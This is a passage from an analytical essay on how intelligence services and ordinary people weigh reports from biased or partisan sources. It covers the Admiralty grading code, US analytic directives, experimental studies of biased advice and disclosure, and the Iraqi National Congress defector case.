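|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An officer gives an F to a source with no record and a 6 to information so new that he has nothing to compare it with, so these are not the worst grades. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the fuller standards that NATO issued in 2003. Under them, an A source is "tried and trusted", and a 5 is for information that contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with how the target usually behaves. Officers must grade the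 source and the information separately, so they can give an A5 to a trusted source with an improbable story, or an E1 to a known liar whose story others confirm.

### Grading one partisan report

Suppose an officer has to grade the exiles' announcement about the tractor factory, starting with the letter. Inspectors have confirmed only four of the group's ten earlier sites, a record that rules out F and suggests D, "not usually reliable". A colleague who remembers how important one of the four sites was might choose C, and the labels give no way to decide between the two grades.

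To choose the number, he has to set aside the group's reputation and judge how well the claim fits everything else he knows. Satellite photographs show guards and night deliveries, which would fit a weapons site but also a factory with a theft problem. No other source mentions weapons work or contradicts the claim, so he grades it 3, "possibly true". An exile newspaper then runs the same story. Before he can raise the grade to 1, he must find out whether the paper had its own informant or copied the announcement. It copied the announcement, so the report goes to the analyst as D3.

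Suppose the same group had instead announced that the factory makes only tractors. The letter would still be D, because it applies to the group, and the number could easily still be 3. But at the rates assumed earlier, the accusation should raise the analyst's belief from 0.30 to 0.39, while the denial should lower it to 0.10. An analyst who relied on the grades would give both statements the same weight.

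The grades also handle the figure of 2,000 workers badly. If the exiles' workforce figures are always exactly 50% too high, the analyst can correct them perfectly, which makes the exiles an excellent source on this subject. But the code records how often a source errs, not in which direction. Because all the exiles' past figures were wrong, an officer who follows the labels will give them the same D or E as a source whose guesses scatter at random.

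It can also give a correct report a poor grade for being surprising. If the ministry's files wrongly record that the site closed years ago, a true report that the site is operating contradicts them and gets a 5.

### What the US rules require about motive

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for finished assessments across the US agencies. These rules call for written descriptions of sources, whereas the Admiralty Code uses grades. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, tells analysts to describe the factors that affect a source's quality, which "can include" its "motivation, possible bias, or expertise". ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, defines a source descriptor as a brief narrative about the quality or credibility of a single source. It repeats the same list of factors after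 "may include".

An analyst may therefore tell her readers that the exiles want the government overthrown, but neither directive strictly requires her to. The directives also don't require her to explain how she accounted for that bias. The sentence "this source opposes the government" would satisfy the rule whether she had cut the group's figures by a third, ignored the group altogether or changed nothing.

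Several other provisions of Directive 206 matter for partisan sources. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form, which makes circular reporting easier to spot. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of which sources corroborate or contradict one another. For intelligence reports, the analyst must take the descriptor from the collector's document, and must flag and explain any substantial change. So if a reports officer has left out a source's links to an exile organisation, the analyst's descriptor starts without them. In a crisis, an agency may send out an assessment before its sourcing is complete and reissue it within 30 days, so a minister who has to decide the same day will have only the first version.

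Directive 203 is much more exact about conclusions than about sources. It assigns percentage ranges to probability words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Neither directive gives a range for "usually reliable" or mentions the Admiralty grades.

A newer standard covers open sources, where most exile groups' announcements first appear. ODNI signed the current version on December 2, 2024 (Federation of American Scientists, *Intelligence Community Directives*), and released it the following March (ODNI 2025). According to Pangea Research, a website on open-source investigation, when a website or data company passes on someone else's material, the citation should identify who created the original and what has changed since. Analysts must also document any AI tool they used, in enough detail for a reader to judge its output.

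In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, the official in charge of open-source work called the standard "the first of several updates." But in April 2026 ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed the same three documents, and in August 2026 its *IC Analytic Standards* still listed June 2023 as the date Directive 203 was last approved.

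### Do raters agree on who has met the standard?

ODNI also uses Directive 203 to score finished assessments on a detailed form. This works only if different raters give the same assessment similar scores. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested this with 15 raters, who all had or were taking a research degree in the humanities. After two hours of training, each rater scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The form had eight of the directive's nine criteria. It left out the one on changes from earlier assessments because these reports had no predecessors.

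The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their marks are unrelated. For a single rater it was 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention. Averaging the marks of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Much of the disagreement came from one criterion, on the use of charts and pictures, and without it the correlation for three raters was 0.76.

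The raters' complaints are more relevant to partisan sources. They found that the criterion on describing sources combined several qualities into one mark, and that analysts got credit on the form for including something whether or not they had done it well. An analyst could earn marks for noting that the exiles are biased without working out how the bias affects their claims.

Professional reviewers might do better than postgraduates, although Marcoci and colleagues saw no obvious reason to expect it, and real assessments are harder to mark than self-contained puzzles. Agreement is also only a precondition for accuracy. Fifteen raters can agree on a mark for an assessment that turns out to be wrong. (Researchers have since used the same directive to test language models.)

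### What officers think the grades mean

Samet's is still the most detailed study of the Admiralty grades themselves. His subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence. They did a series of written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later. The group was somewhat select, because he had dropped another 12 officers for incoherent answers.

In one task, each captain imagined a report that the enemy would attack his camp the next day, and estimated the probability of an attack for each of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5. The average estimate was 96 per cent for A1 and 14 per cent for E5. The number affected these estimates more than the letter did. Two steps down in the letter generally lowered the estimate about as much as one step down in the number, and A3 and C2 both averaged 74 per cent. In another task, the captains had to choose one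 report from each pair, in which one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. They chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades. Samet compared every pair of captains and found an average correlation of 0.89 between their rankings of the 25 combinations. They agreed much less on the probabilities. For a report labelled only "fairly reliable", some gave a probability of 40 per cent and others 80, a sixfold difference in odds (2 to 3 versus 4 to 1). The range was the same for "possibly true".

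Samet's averages also suggest that a second grade adds little. The letter B alone meant 73 per cent to the captains, the number 2 alone meant 79, and B2 meant 81. If the letter and number were independent evidence, and the chance of an attack was 50 per cent beforehand, B2 would justify about 91 per cent. The captains' 81 makes sense if the two grades mostly repeat each other, and most of the captains thought they did. When one grade was missing, 27 of the 37 used the other to guess it. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

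Samet considers this reasonable. Good sources send true reports more often, so honest grading would produce some correlation between letters and numbers.

In an Army field exercise that Samet describes, fewer than half of the reports had any grade. Of the graded reports, 87 per cent had matching positions on the two scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74 per cent were B2, so the grades couldn't help an analyst choose among most of them. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the instructors' answer roughly one time in seven on the letter and about half the time on the number. This is a problem because Samet's captains relied most on the number.

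### The same question fifty years later

Kelly and colleagues ran a similar test with 74 working analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw only a grade such as A5, without a report. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Only 62 per cent of the analysts said they were familiar with the grading scales.

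Here the letter and the number had about equal influence. The analysts rated an E1 as somewhat more likely to be accurate than an A5, but they showed no clear preference in less extreme pairs, such as A3 against C1. The public showed no clear preference in any pair. The results may differ from Samet's partly because his captains had a concrete event to think about, an attack on a camp, while these participants had only the code.

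The wording of the question affected how much weight the analysts gave to the source. When Kelly and colleagues asked how *trustworthy* the information was, the analysts favoured the better letter in all three pairs, even though the question was about the information, not its source. An analyst who asks herself whether she trusts a well-supported claim from a disreputable group will therefore tend to rate it lower than one who asks whether it is accurate. Fortunately, the analysts' willingness to use information followed their accuracy ratings rather than their trustworthiness ratings.

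In both groups, the number also made less difference when the letter was bad. That is questionable when a report has been confirmed, because once inspectors have found the site, it hardly matters that the people who first announced it are often wrong.

Researchers have disagreed about whether conflicting grades confuse people. In a 2023 study, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu asked 57 analysts to rate the same codes twice. The analysts' answers seemed least stable for codes such as A5 and E1, where the letter and the number conflict. Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later found that the measure of stability was flawed because it tended to show smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, where people place A1 and E5.

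With a different measure, mildly mismatched codes such as A3 produced the most stable answers in both the new and older data. But this measure slightly penalises extreme answers, so it may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The fairest test compares codes that people place near the middle of the scale. In the older data, C3 produced clearly more stable answers than E1, but not clearly more stable answers than A5. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence that conflict between grades makes answers somewhat less stable.

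People also use the same grades inconsistently across different tasks. According to Kelly and colleagues, Samet compared officers' choices between pairs of reports with the probabilities the officers had assigned to the same grades. In about a third of cases, the probabilities were tied or contradicted the choice.

### From a grade to a conclusion

An analyst who understands a grade perfectly still has to combine it with what the report describes. Johnson studied 22 enlisted soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters and found that they applied a fixed discount. He told them how reliable each source was and how strongly each item of evidence would favour one of two hypotheses if true, so they had no vague labels to interpret. Compared with Bayes' rule, their odds were generally too cautious, but generally overconfident for the least reliable sources.

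Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used the Admiralty grades in a fictional police inquiry. Their 227 participants, Canadians with university degrees, had to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check and statements from two informants, with grades such as A1, C3 or F3. Participants had first stated the probability they attached to each grade. They then changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required given their own numbers, so disagreement about what the grades meant could not explain the gap.

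Giving analysts a structured method may not remedy this half-heartedness. Some participants used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, designed by Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst quoted earlier. The analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, rates each item's quality, and marks how consistent it is with each hypothesis. The method brought no improvement on any of the researchers' tests, and it led participants to count evidence that fitted both hypotheses equally well as if it favoured one of them.

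A source's grade can change after the analyst has reached a judgment, for instance when a collector learns that an informant has been taking money from an exile group. Two experiments examined whether intelligence analysts then revise their judgments. One used a few pieces of intelligence and graded sources only as reliable or not. The other used more sources and a five-point scale, and analysts in it were less likely to change their judgments significantly. The researchers suspect that the amount of material was the reason, but the finer scale could also have made the change in grade less clear. Whatever the reason, the second experiment is closer to analysts' daily work, so a late correction may leave a discredited source's influence largely intact.

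### Objections to the code, and proposed repairs

Vague labels are the easiest fault to demonstrate and, in principle, to fix. Samet proposed giving each report a single number, the probability that it is true, based on everything the evaluator knows. NATO staff officers had argued for a numerical system in a February 1970 letter, partly because numbers would mean the same thing in every language. In 2019, Irwin and Mandel also recommended that evaluators estimate numerically how likely the information is to be accurate, and they drew up questions for evaluators to ask routinely.

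Numbers have a great advantage over grades like "fairly reliable" because somebody can check them. If an officer gives 70 per cent to a hundred reports, about 70 should turn out to be true, and if only 40 do, he can learn from it.

A single probability would also avoid treating two overlapping judgments as independent, but it can lead the analyst to count evidence twice. The officer who graded the tractor factory report took the satellite photographs into account. If he sends the analyst a probability of 48 per cent (the average probability Samet's captains assigned to D3) and she then adjusts it for the same photographs, she counts them twice. The current rating from 1 to 6 has the same problem. A likelihood ratio would avoid it and would also record the direction of the exiles' bias, with 1.5 for an accusation and 0.25 for a denial. But the officer would need to know how often the group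 accuses innocent factories.

Another objection is that a source gets only one letter grade for all subjects, from the location of buildings to the intentions of ministers. Samet suggested keeping a separate record for each category of information from a source. This would help most with sources that report often, because dividing a short record leaves few cases in each category. Ten announcements from an exile group, divided among five subjects, would leave an average of two per subject.

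The top rating, 1, has a different problem. Its label, "confirmed by other sources", describes the kind of support a claim has, while the labels below it describe how probable the claim is. Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources confirm a highly improbable story. If they all heard it from the same man, the correct grade may be 4 or 5, but an officer who follows the label's wording could give it a 1. People are bad at noticing shared origins without help. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier experiment in which people who used Heuer's method treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the duplication easier to see. An evaluator could guard against this error by recording who first made the claim behind each confirmation.

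Other proposals keep the grades but change what they describe. Icard would replace the letters and numbers with nine categories, which combine a rating of the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with a rating of the content (true, false or indeterminate). This distinguishes a liar from a careless observer, which a D grade does not, but an evaluator still couldn't record which side a liar favors. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing Icard's scheme against the existing code.

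Fixed procedures for choosing a grade look less promising. In the follow-up to the Army exercise, some officers worked through a flow diagram of simple questions, and their grades were no better. Using several evaluators looks more promising. Mandel and Irwin suggested in 2024 that services could collect many people's judgments of the same information and combine them. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, using three raters raised consistency from 0.37 to 0.61. Combining judgments would not remove a prejudice that the whole group shares, however. If every evaluator dislikes the exiles, the average of their grades will be more precise than a single grade but just as unfair.

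The easiest fix for partisan sources would be to keep the code and add a line beneath it: "Opposes the government. Has named ten sites, of which inspectors confirmed four. Workforce figures are about 50% too high." Directive 206 already has a place for such a line in the source descriptor. An officer could write it in a minute if somebody had kept a record of the source's past claims. The line would let the analyst apply a bias offset, which she can't work out from a grade of D3 alone.

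### Why services might keep a crude code

The strongest evidence for the code is that Samet's captains agreed on how the grades ranked. An analyst with forty reports and two hours mainly needs to know what to read first, and a ranking is enough for that. In Kelly and colleagues' experiments, the public ranked the grades much as the analysts did, so a partner service or a newly posted officer can use them with almost no training.

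A letter grade also reveals little about who the source is. A C indicates only that past reports were fairly good, while a paragraph about an exile group's access to a factory might identify the one engineer who could have supplied the documents. Separate grades also give some protection against the double counting described earlier, even if they overlap.

Officers might not fill in a longer form. In the Army exercise, they left more than half of the reports without even a letter-and-number grade. A form that asked for error rates by subject, the direction of past errors and the origin of each confirmation would be far more useful to an analyst, but only when officers completed it. A service could ask for the full form when a partisan source's claim might lead to sanctions or bombing, and accept a grade such as D3 for other reports.

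## Experiments on how people treat advice from interested parties

Most people who take advice from interested parties have no grading scale for it. A buyer might listen to the seller's mechanic, for example, or a patient to a doctor whose research a drug company funds. Psychologists and economists have put students and paid online volunteers in similar positions, and found that participants mostly correct for bias in the right direction without any training. Researchers can judge whether the correction is the right size only when they know the true answer, and in those cases it is usually too small.

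### Corrections in the right direction

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked 121 undergraduates to price hypothetical used cars. The students saw a car's blue book value (a standard price for its model, age and mileage), estimates from people who had inspected it, or both. Each inspector was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent, and their expertise ranged from that of an ordinary driver to that of an expert mechanic. Students asked to find a fair price treated a $500 estimate as $538 if it came from the buyer's friend and as $459 if it came from the seller's. They took $33 (11%) off a $300 estimate from the seller's friend and $49 (7%) off a $700 one, so the discount grew in dollars but shrank as a percentage.

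The students also gave a biased expert over a third less weight than an independent one. This is roughly the discount the shrinkage formula gives for someone who knows which way a source leans but not how far. For a car with a blue book value of $550 that an expert valued at $700, the researchers' fitted model predicts that the students would set a price of about $660 if the expert was independent and $619 if he was the seller's friend. The students gave biased amateurs no less weight than independent ones, which is also reasonable, because an amateur's guess is so noisy that some uncertainty about his bias hardly makes it worse. There was weak evidence that students acting for the seller gave extra weight to a buyer's friend who named a high price, against the buyer's interest.

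But the cars did not exist, so no price was correct, and an offset of $40 could be far too large or too small. The instructions had also explained which way each friend was likely to lean.

People can also consider why a source might mislead them. In the small study that accompanied their model of the ideal listener, Oktar and colleagues asked 77 adults how good a credit card was after somebody recommended it. If a stranger stood to earn a large referral bonus, the recommendation could push people's opinion of the card below neutral. A larger follow-up with 626 participants, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, added recommendations of houses and medicines. It varied how close the adviser was to the participant and how much the adviser stood to gain. In the credit card case, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner,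 and the bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000. Bigger bonuses made people more sceptical, but less so when they thought the adviser cared about them.

A crude rule that subtracts the adviser's gain from his goodwill could produce the same pattern. It explained 31.9 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the full Bayesian model explained 31.7 per cent. So the researchers ran a second experiment, with 555 participants, in which the adviser and the listener gained together, for example by splitting the referral bonus equally. People trusted the advice more as the bonus grew. The crude rule predicted the opposite, while the Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average answers in each scenario.

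This is good evidence that people do not apply a flat discount to anyone with a stake. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a shared interest by themselves, because the researchers explained it to them and excluded 83 people who still had not understood. The participants also rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers fitted the model's settings to those ratings, so the close match does not show that the discounts were the right size. (Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.)

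When a source selects which evidence to show, its audience has to make a different inference, from what the source has shown to what it probably does not have. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studied this inference with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows her one. One contestant wins if she says "longer", and the other wins if she says "shorter". A six-inch stick is above the midpoint, but if the "longer" contestant shows it, he surely would have shown a longer one if he had it.

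The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then played the judge. Two-thirds expected the most favourable stick. When this group saw weak evidence, such as the six-inch stick, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other third averaged 50.1, so as a group they did not count the absence of stronger evidence against the contestant.

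Even the two-thirds may have reacted too little. If a judge is certain that the contestant has shown his longest stick, the other four must all be shorter than six inches. If all lengths were equally likely initially, the chance that the average is still above five inches is only about 4 per cent. People who were unsure of the contestant's strategy could reasonably have kept a higher estimate, and Barnett and colleagues did not measure how sure they were. Claims are also easier to judge in the game than in real life, because contestants cannot forge a stick and the judge knows how many there are.

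### Corrections that stop short

To measure how much people correct for biased advice, researchers need advice about something with a known value. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 students were either advisers, who could examine each jar closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when their estimator guessed high. In one version, estimators also saw a note in large bold type under the advice, disclosing this conflict of interest.

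| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| From high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. Advisers may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate, as theory predicts strategic sources will. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. Estimators would have had to take an extra $4 off the average advice to do as well as they would have without the disclosure. The researchers conclude that people generally do not discount biased advice enough, even after an honest disclosure.

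These advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to protect, unlike an exile group or a doctor, who expects to be heard again. But *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, describes a coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations at stake, and concludes that disclosure can still make matters worse. Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most biased advisers outside the laboratory believe at least some of what they say.

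One reason for undercorrection is that a number influences people's estimates even when they distrust it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from somebody trying to make them answer too high, some that it came from somebody trying to make them answer too low, and some that it was random, while others got only a vague warning. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. With so few students for four warnings, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But Cain also cites a mock trial in which the judge told jurors that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was still $15 million when the plaintiff asked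 for between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the plaintiff asked for between $50 million and $150 million.

People judge biased sources better when they can compare the sources' claims with the truth, but still imperfectly. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran had 200 people run an imaginary art gallery and choose which paintings to sell. Agencies told them what each painting had fetched. Some agencies reported $3 too much on average, some $3 too little and some the right amount, and all were equally noisy. For one block of 24 sales, participants saw both the true price and the agency's figure. After that they saw only the agency's figure, although their pay still depended on the true prices.

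Judging by their choices, participants subtracted about $1.90 from the figures of agencies that reported too much and added about $0.95 to the figures of agencies that reported too little, though the difference between these corrections could be chance. They did not learn more slowly from biased agencies than from neutral ones, so they were not simply giving the biased agencies less weight. Their offsets were of roughly the right kind but too small.

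Some undercorrection would be rational. A participant saw each agency's figure beside the truth only about a dozen times, and the figures were noisy, so she should not have been sure of the bias. But under the shrinkage formula, a participant who knew how common each type of agency was would have corrected by about $2.70. Participants may have strongly believed at the start that agencies are honest. They also had little to gain from correcting, since the task was to choose the better painting and a biased agency inflated its figures for all the paintings equally. Vidal-Perez and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They had told participants that the agencies' biases came from past experience and not from any motive, so the result may not carry over to sources that people suspect of having one.

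The participants also misjudged honest sources. After a period without seeing the true prices, those who had dealt with both a neutral agency and one that overstated prices tended to conclude that the neutral agency was understating them. Similarly, an analyst who reads an exile group's figures every day and only partly corrects them might come to think that a neutral inspector is understating the programme.

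### When the reader has a side

In all of these experiments the source was biased, but in politics the reader often has a stake too. In *When politics trumps truth*, Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024) studied two samples of American adults, of about 630 and about 1,100 people, during the 2020 presidential campaign. Supporters and opponents of Donald Trump rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the events in various headlines had happened. Half of the political headlines were real and the researchers had invented the rest, including "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion".

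In the larger sample, people rated true headlines 0.51 points higher than false ones, but they rated headlines that suited their side 1.17 points higher than headlines that did not. Schwalbe and colleagues report that political fit also affected ratings of true headlines more than ratings of false ones, so people were more prone to disbelieve unwelcome true headlines than to believe welcome false ones. Reasoning skill did not remove this bias. According to the abstract quoted in You Are Not So Smart's *Why resistance to facts we would rather not believe can be stronger* (2026), better reasoners were more accurate when the truth suited their politics.

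How much political fit seems to matter relative to truth depends on the headlines researchers choose. If they choose surprising truths and plausible inventions, truth will seem to count for little. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* mentions a 2021 review that found the reverse, with truth mattering more than four times as much as political fit. Schwalbe and colleagues, the Stanford team, attribute the difference to their methods, which included inventing the false headlines, hiding the names of the news outlets and disguising the purpose of the study. Woon (2017), in *Political Lie Detection*, asked people to judge real statements by politicians and found that their judgments tracked those of an independent fact-checking organisation. Naming the politician polarised the answers but usually did not weaken that relationship much. Because Schwalbe and colleagues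 showed no outlets, their result concerns which claims people find believable and does not directly measure how far people discount an opposing source.

*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that trusting one's own side can be an honest attempt to find the truth. A common alternative explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people believe what their friends and allies believe because belonging matters more to them than being right. According to the paper, people judge a source by its competence and goodwill. Somebody who shares a reader's interests has less reason to deceive her, and somebody who shares her values is more likely to recommend policies she would endorse if she understood the details. On this view, the more heated a dispute becomes, the more reason she has to suspect the other side of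 trying to manipulate her.

The paper cites several experiments in support. In one, persuasive messages about a policy moved Trump and Biden voters about as much even when they knew that their own leader disagreed. In another, partisans moved towards a position after learning that the opposing party's leader held it. Both results count against the idea that people simply follow their party, though neither shows that they give each side the weight it deserves. A third experiment found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by at least 60 per cent. This suggests that many people had been giving answers that favoured their party rather than stating what they believed, but it offers little evidence about how they formed their actual beliefs.

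There are good objections to treating shared allegiance as a sign of honesty. Political allies exploit their followers too, and a politician who lies in public misleads his own supporters along with everyone else. People also extend partisan trust to subjects where it seems irrelevant. In an experiment the paper discusses, participants preferred to take advice about classifying shapes from political allies. The paper replies that they may have expected strangers with other values to answer carelessly or dishonestly. It concedes that people sometimes trust their own side too much, but maintains that this can be an honest mistake.

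Both explanations predict most of these findings. A woman who sincerely expects her party's sources to be right 80 per cent of the time will reject many true reports from the other side, and so will a woman who wants to please her friends. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would have to measure how accurate people expect each source to be, then show them whether its reports were right.

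Suppose a participant initially trusts her own side's source as much as if she had seen it get 8 out of 10 claims right, and the opposing source as much as if she had seen it get 5 out of 10 right. She then watches each source make ten new factual claims. Her side's source gets 4 right and the opposing source gets 8. If she is trying to be accurate, she should now expect her side's source to be right 60 per cent of the time (12 out of 20) and the opposing source 65 per cent (13 out of 20), so she should slightly prefer the opposing source. If she still prefers her own side's source by a wide margin, her initial trust cannot explain that preference.

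A participant who keeps favoring her own side might just be slow to learn, so the experiment also needs to vary the social reward. The experimenter could tell a random half of the participants that members of their own party will see their answers. Everyone would later bet money, in private, on new claims from the same sources. If the observed group still bet more on its own side than the other group did, the wish to belong would have changed what its members believed and not just what they said. If the groups bet alike and both followed the sources' records, the honest-inference account would be much more plausible. For an analyst, though, honest overconfidence in a friendly source is as dangerous as motivated overconfidence, and checking the source's record is a remedy for both.

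### What disclosure leaves out

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, which requires advisers to admit their bias. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced doctors' prescriptions of several kinds of drug. A federal law that required disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment, and concentrated larger sums on fewer doctors. These studies measure what doctors and companies did, but not whether patients who learned of a payment discounted their doctor's advice by a sensible amount.

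Estimators learned from the note under the coin-jar advice that the adviser wanted a high guess. This gave them the direction of the bias but not its size, so they could hardly know how much to discount the advice. Cain points out that to work out the size, a reader would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the money, how far professional standards restrain him, and how a conflict of interest can distort the judgment of somebody who means to be honest.

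An adviser's track record would help the person being advised more than the disclosure of a conflict of interest. Cain cites figures for American stock analysts, whose banks often wanted business from the companies they rated. By the end of the 1990s, these analysts were issuing about 50 "buy" recommendations for every "sell". If half of the shares deserved a "buy", the likelihood ratio of a "buy" was at most about 1.04, so it was almost worthless as evidence, while a "sell" was worth taking seriously. An investor could work that out from the proportion of "buys" to "sells", but not from a statement that the analyst's employer "may" do business with the company.

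The record also has to come from a period when the source's audience knew about the bias. In the coin-jar experiment, an estimator who had learned that conflicted advisers usually added $3.32 would have made less than half the necessary correction once disclosure began. The gallery managers undercorrected even after seeing the agencies' errors for themselves, so whoever holds the record might do better to correct the figure for the reader. The exile group's workforce figures run about 50 per cent too high, so a report could first give "probably about 1,300 workers" and then mention the group's own figure of 2,000.

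## Case records: exile groups, an informant and a campaign-funded dossier

Intelligence agencies often don't know what a source wants or whether a claim is true, whereas experimenters know what their advisers want and what the jar of coins is worth. Outsiders seldom learn how an agency weighed a partisan source unless a failure or scandal forces an inquiry. Four cases are documented well enough to trace a claim from its source to the officials who used it. They involve a group of Iraqi exiles, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, the Iranian exiles who exposed Natanz, and a dossier on Donald Trump that his opponents paid for.

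### The Iraqi National Congress

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an umbrella group led by the exile Ahmad Chalabi, openly wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In a June 2002 memorandum to a Senate committee, the group described an "information-collection program" that supplied reports on Iraq to the government and the press. According to OODA Loop's *Data From Iraqi Exiles Under Scrutiny*, the US government funded this program, so it was in effect funding lobbying directed at itself.

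In *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, Rockefeller (2006), the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that the intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned about the group. According to him, they warned that hostile intelligence services had penetrated it and that it would use its American ties to promote its own agenda. The State Department had also complained about how the group managed its money. The National Security Council nevertheless moved the programme to the Pentagon, whose Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took it over in October 2002.

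The defectors the group produced varied widely. The main official record is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006). The table draws on a source-by-source summary of that report in Orton's *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (2019). Orton is sympathetic to the group.

| Source | What he offered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
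| One | Military sites and conventional weapons, plus guesses about banned weapons that he said were guesses | The military information checked out; analysts' extrapolations had circulated as if they were his claims |
| Two | Mobile biological weapons laboratories | The DIA declared him a fabricator |
| Four | Training of non-Iraqi Arabs at a camp called Salman Pak | Postwar investigators found that Iraqi intelligence had trained foreigners there; he never claimed to know of any al-Qaeda link |
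| Five | Life in Saddam's inner circle, and a visit to Baghdad by Osama bin Laden | Family details and telephone numbers were accurate; no sign of the visit has emerged |
| Eighteen | Nuclear secrets | He described types of reactor that do not exist, and officers dropped him at once |

The group's best reporting came just before and during the invasion. The DIA found it "highly useful" for locating hospitals, which helped coalition forces avoid bombing them, and largely accurate on Saddam's internal security services. By then the exiles and the US Army wanted the same thing. The exiles had nothing to gain from misreporting a hospital's location, but they had much to gain from stories about weapons before the decision to invade.

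Source Two caused the most trouble. He passed a polygraph after the DIA first questioned him in February 2002, but a foreign service had already found him unreliable. In May the DIA issued a fabrication notice, a warning to other agencies. *America's Chalabi Legacy* (Parry, 2015) quotes its conclusion that the INC had coached him. But the DIA did not withdraw the report based on his story or attach the warning to it, and by July analysts were using the report again. It supported five CIA assessments, the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (the agencies' joint judgment on Iraq's weapons) and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The Silberman–Robb Commission found that a DIA official who knew about the notice had attended the meetings to check Powell's speech, but had not realised that the passage under discussion came from Source Two.

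How much the INC's claims mattered is disputed. Rockefeller said the committee had concluded that the group tried to influence American policy by passing false information through defectors. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, and four colleagues dissented. *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, a New York Times report from September 2006, quotes their view that information from the group "played little role" in judgments about Iraq's weapons. The commission had reached a similar view in 2005, finding that the estimate used two INC sources, both of whom the CIA later judged to be fabricators, and that they had a negligible effect on the overall assessments. The two positions are compatible, since the group could have tried to influence policy without much affecting the weapons judgments.

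Muhammad al-Zubaidi, a former member, said his ex-colleagues "intentionally exaggerated all the information" to draw the United States into war (The Daily Star, *Defectors' reports on WMD embellished*, 2004). Zubaidi had split with the group the year before, so his accusation should be discounted somewhat too.

### Curveball

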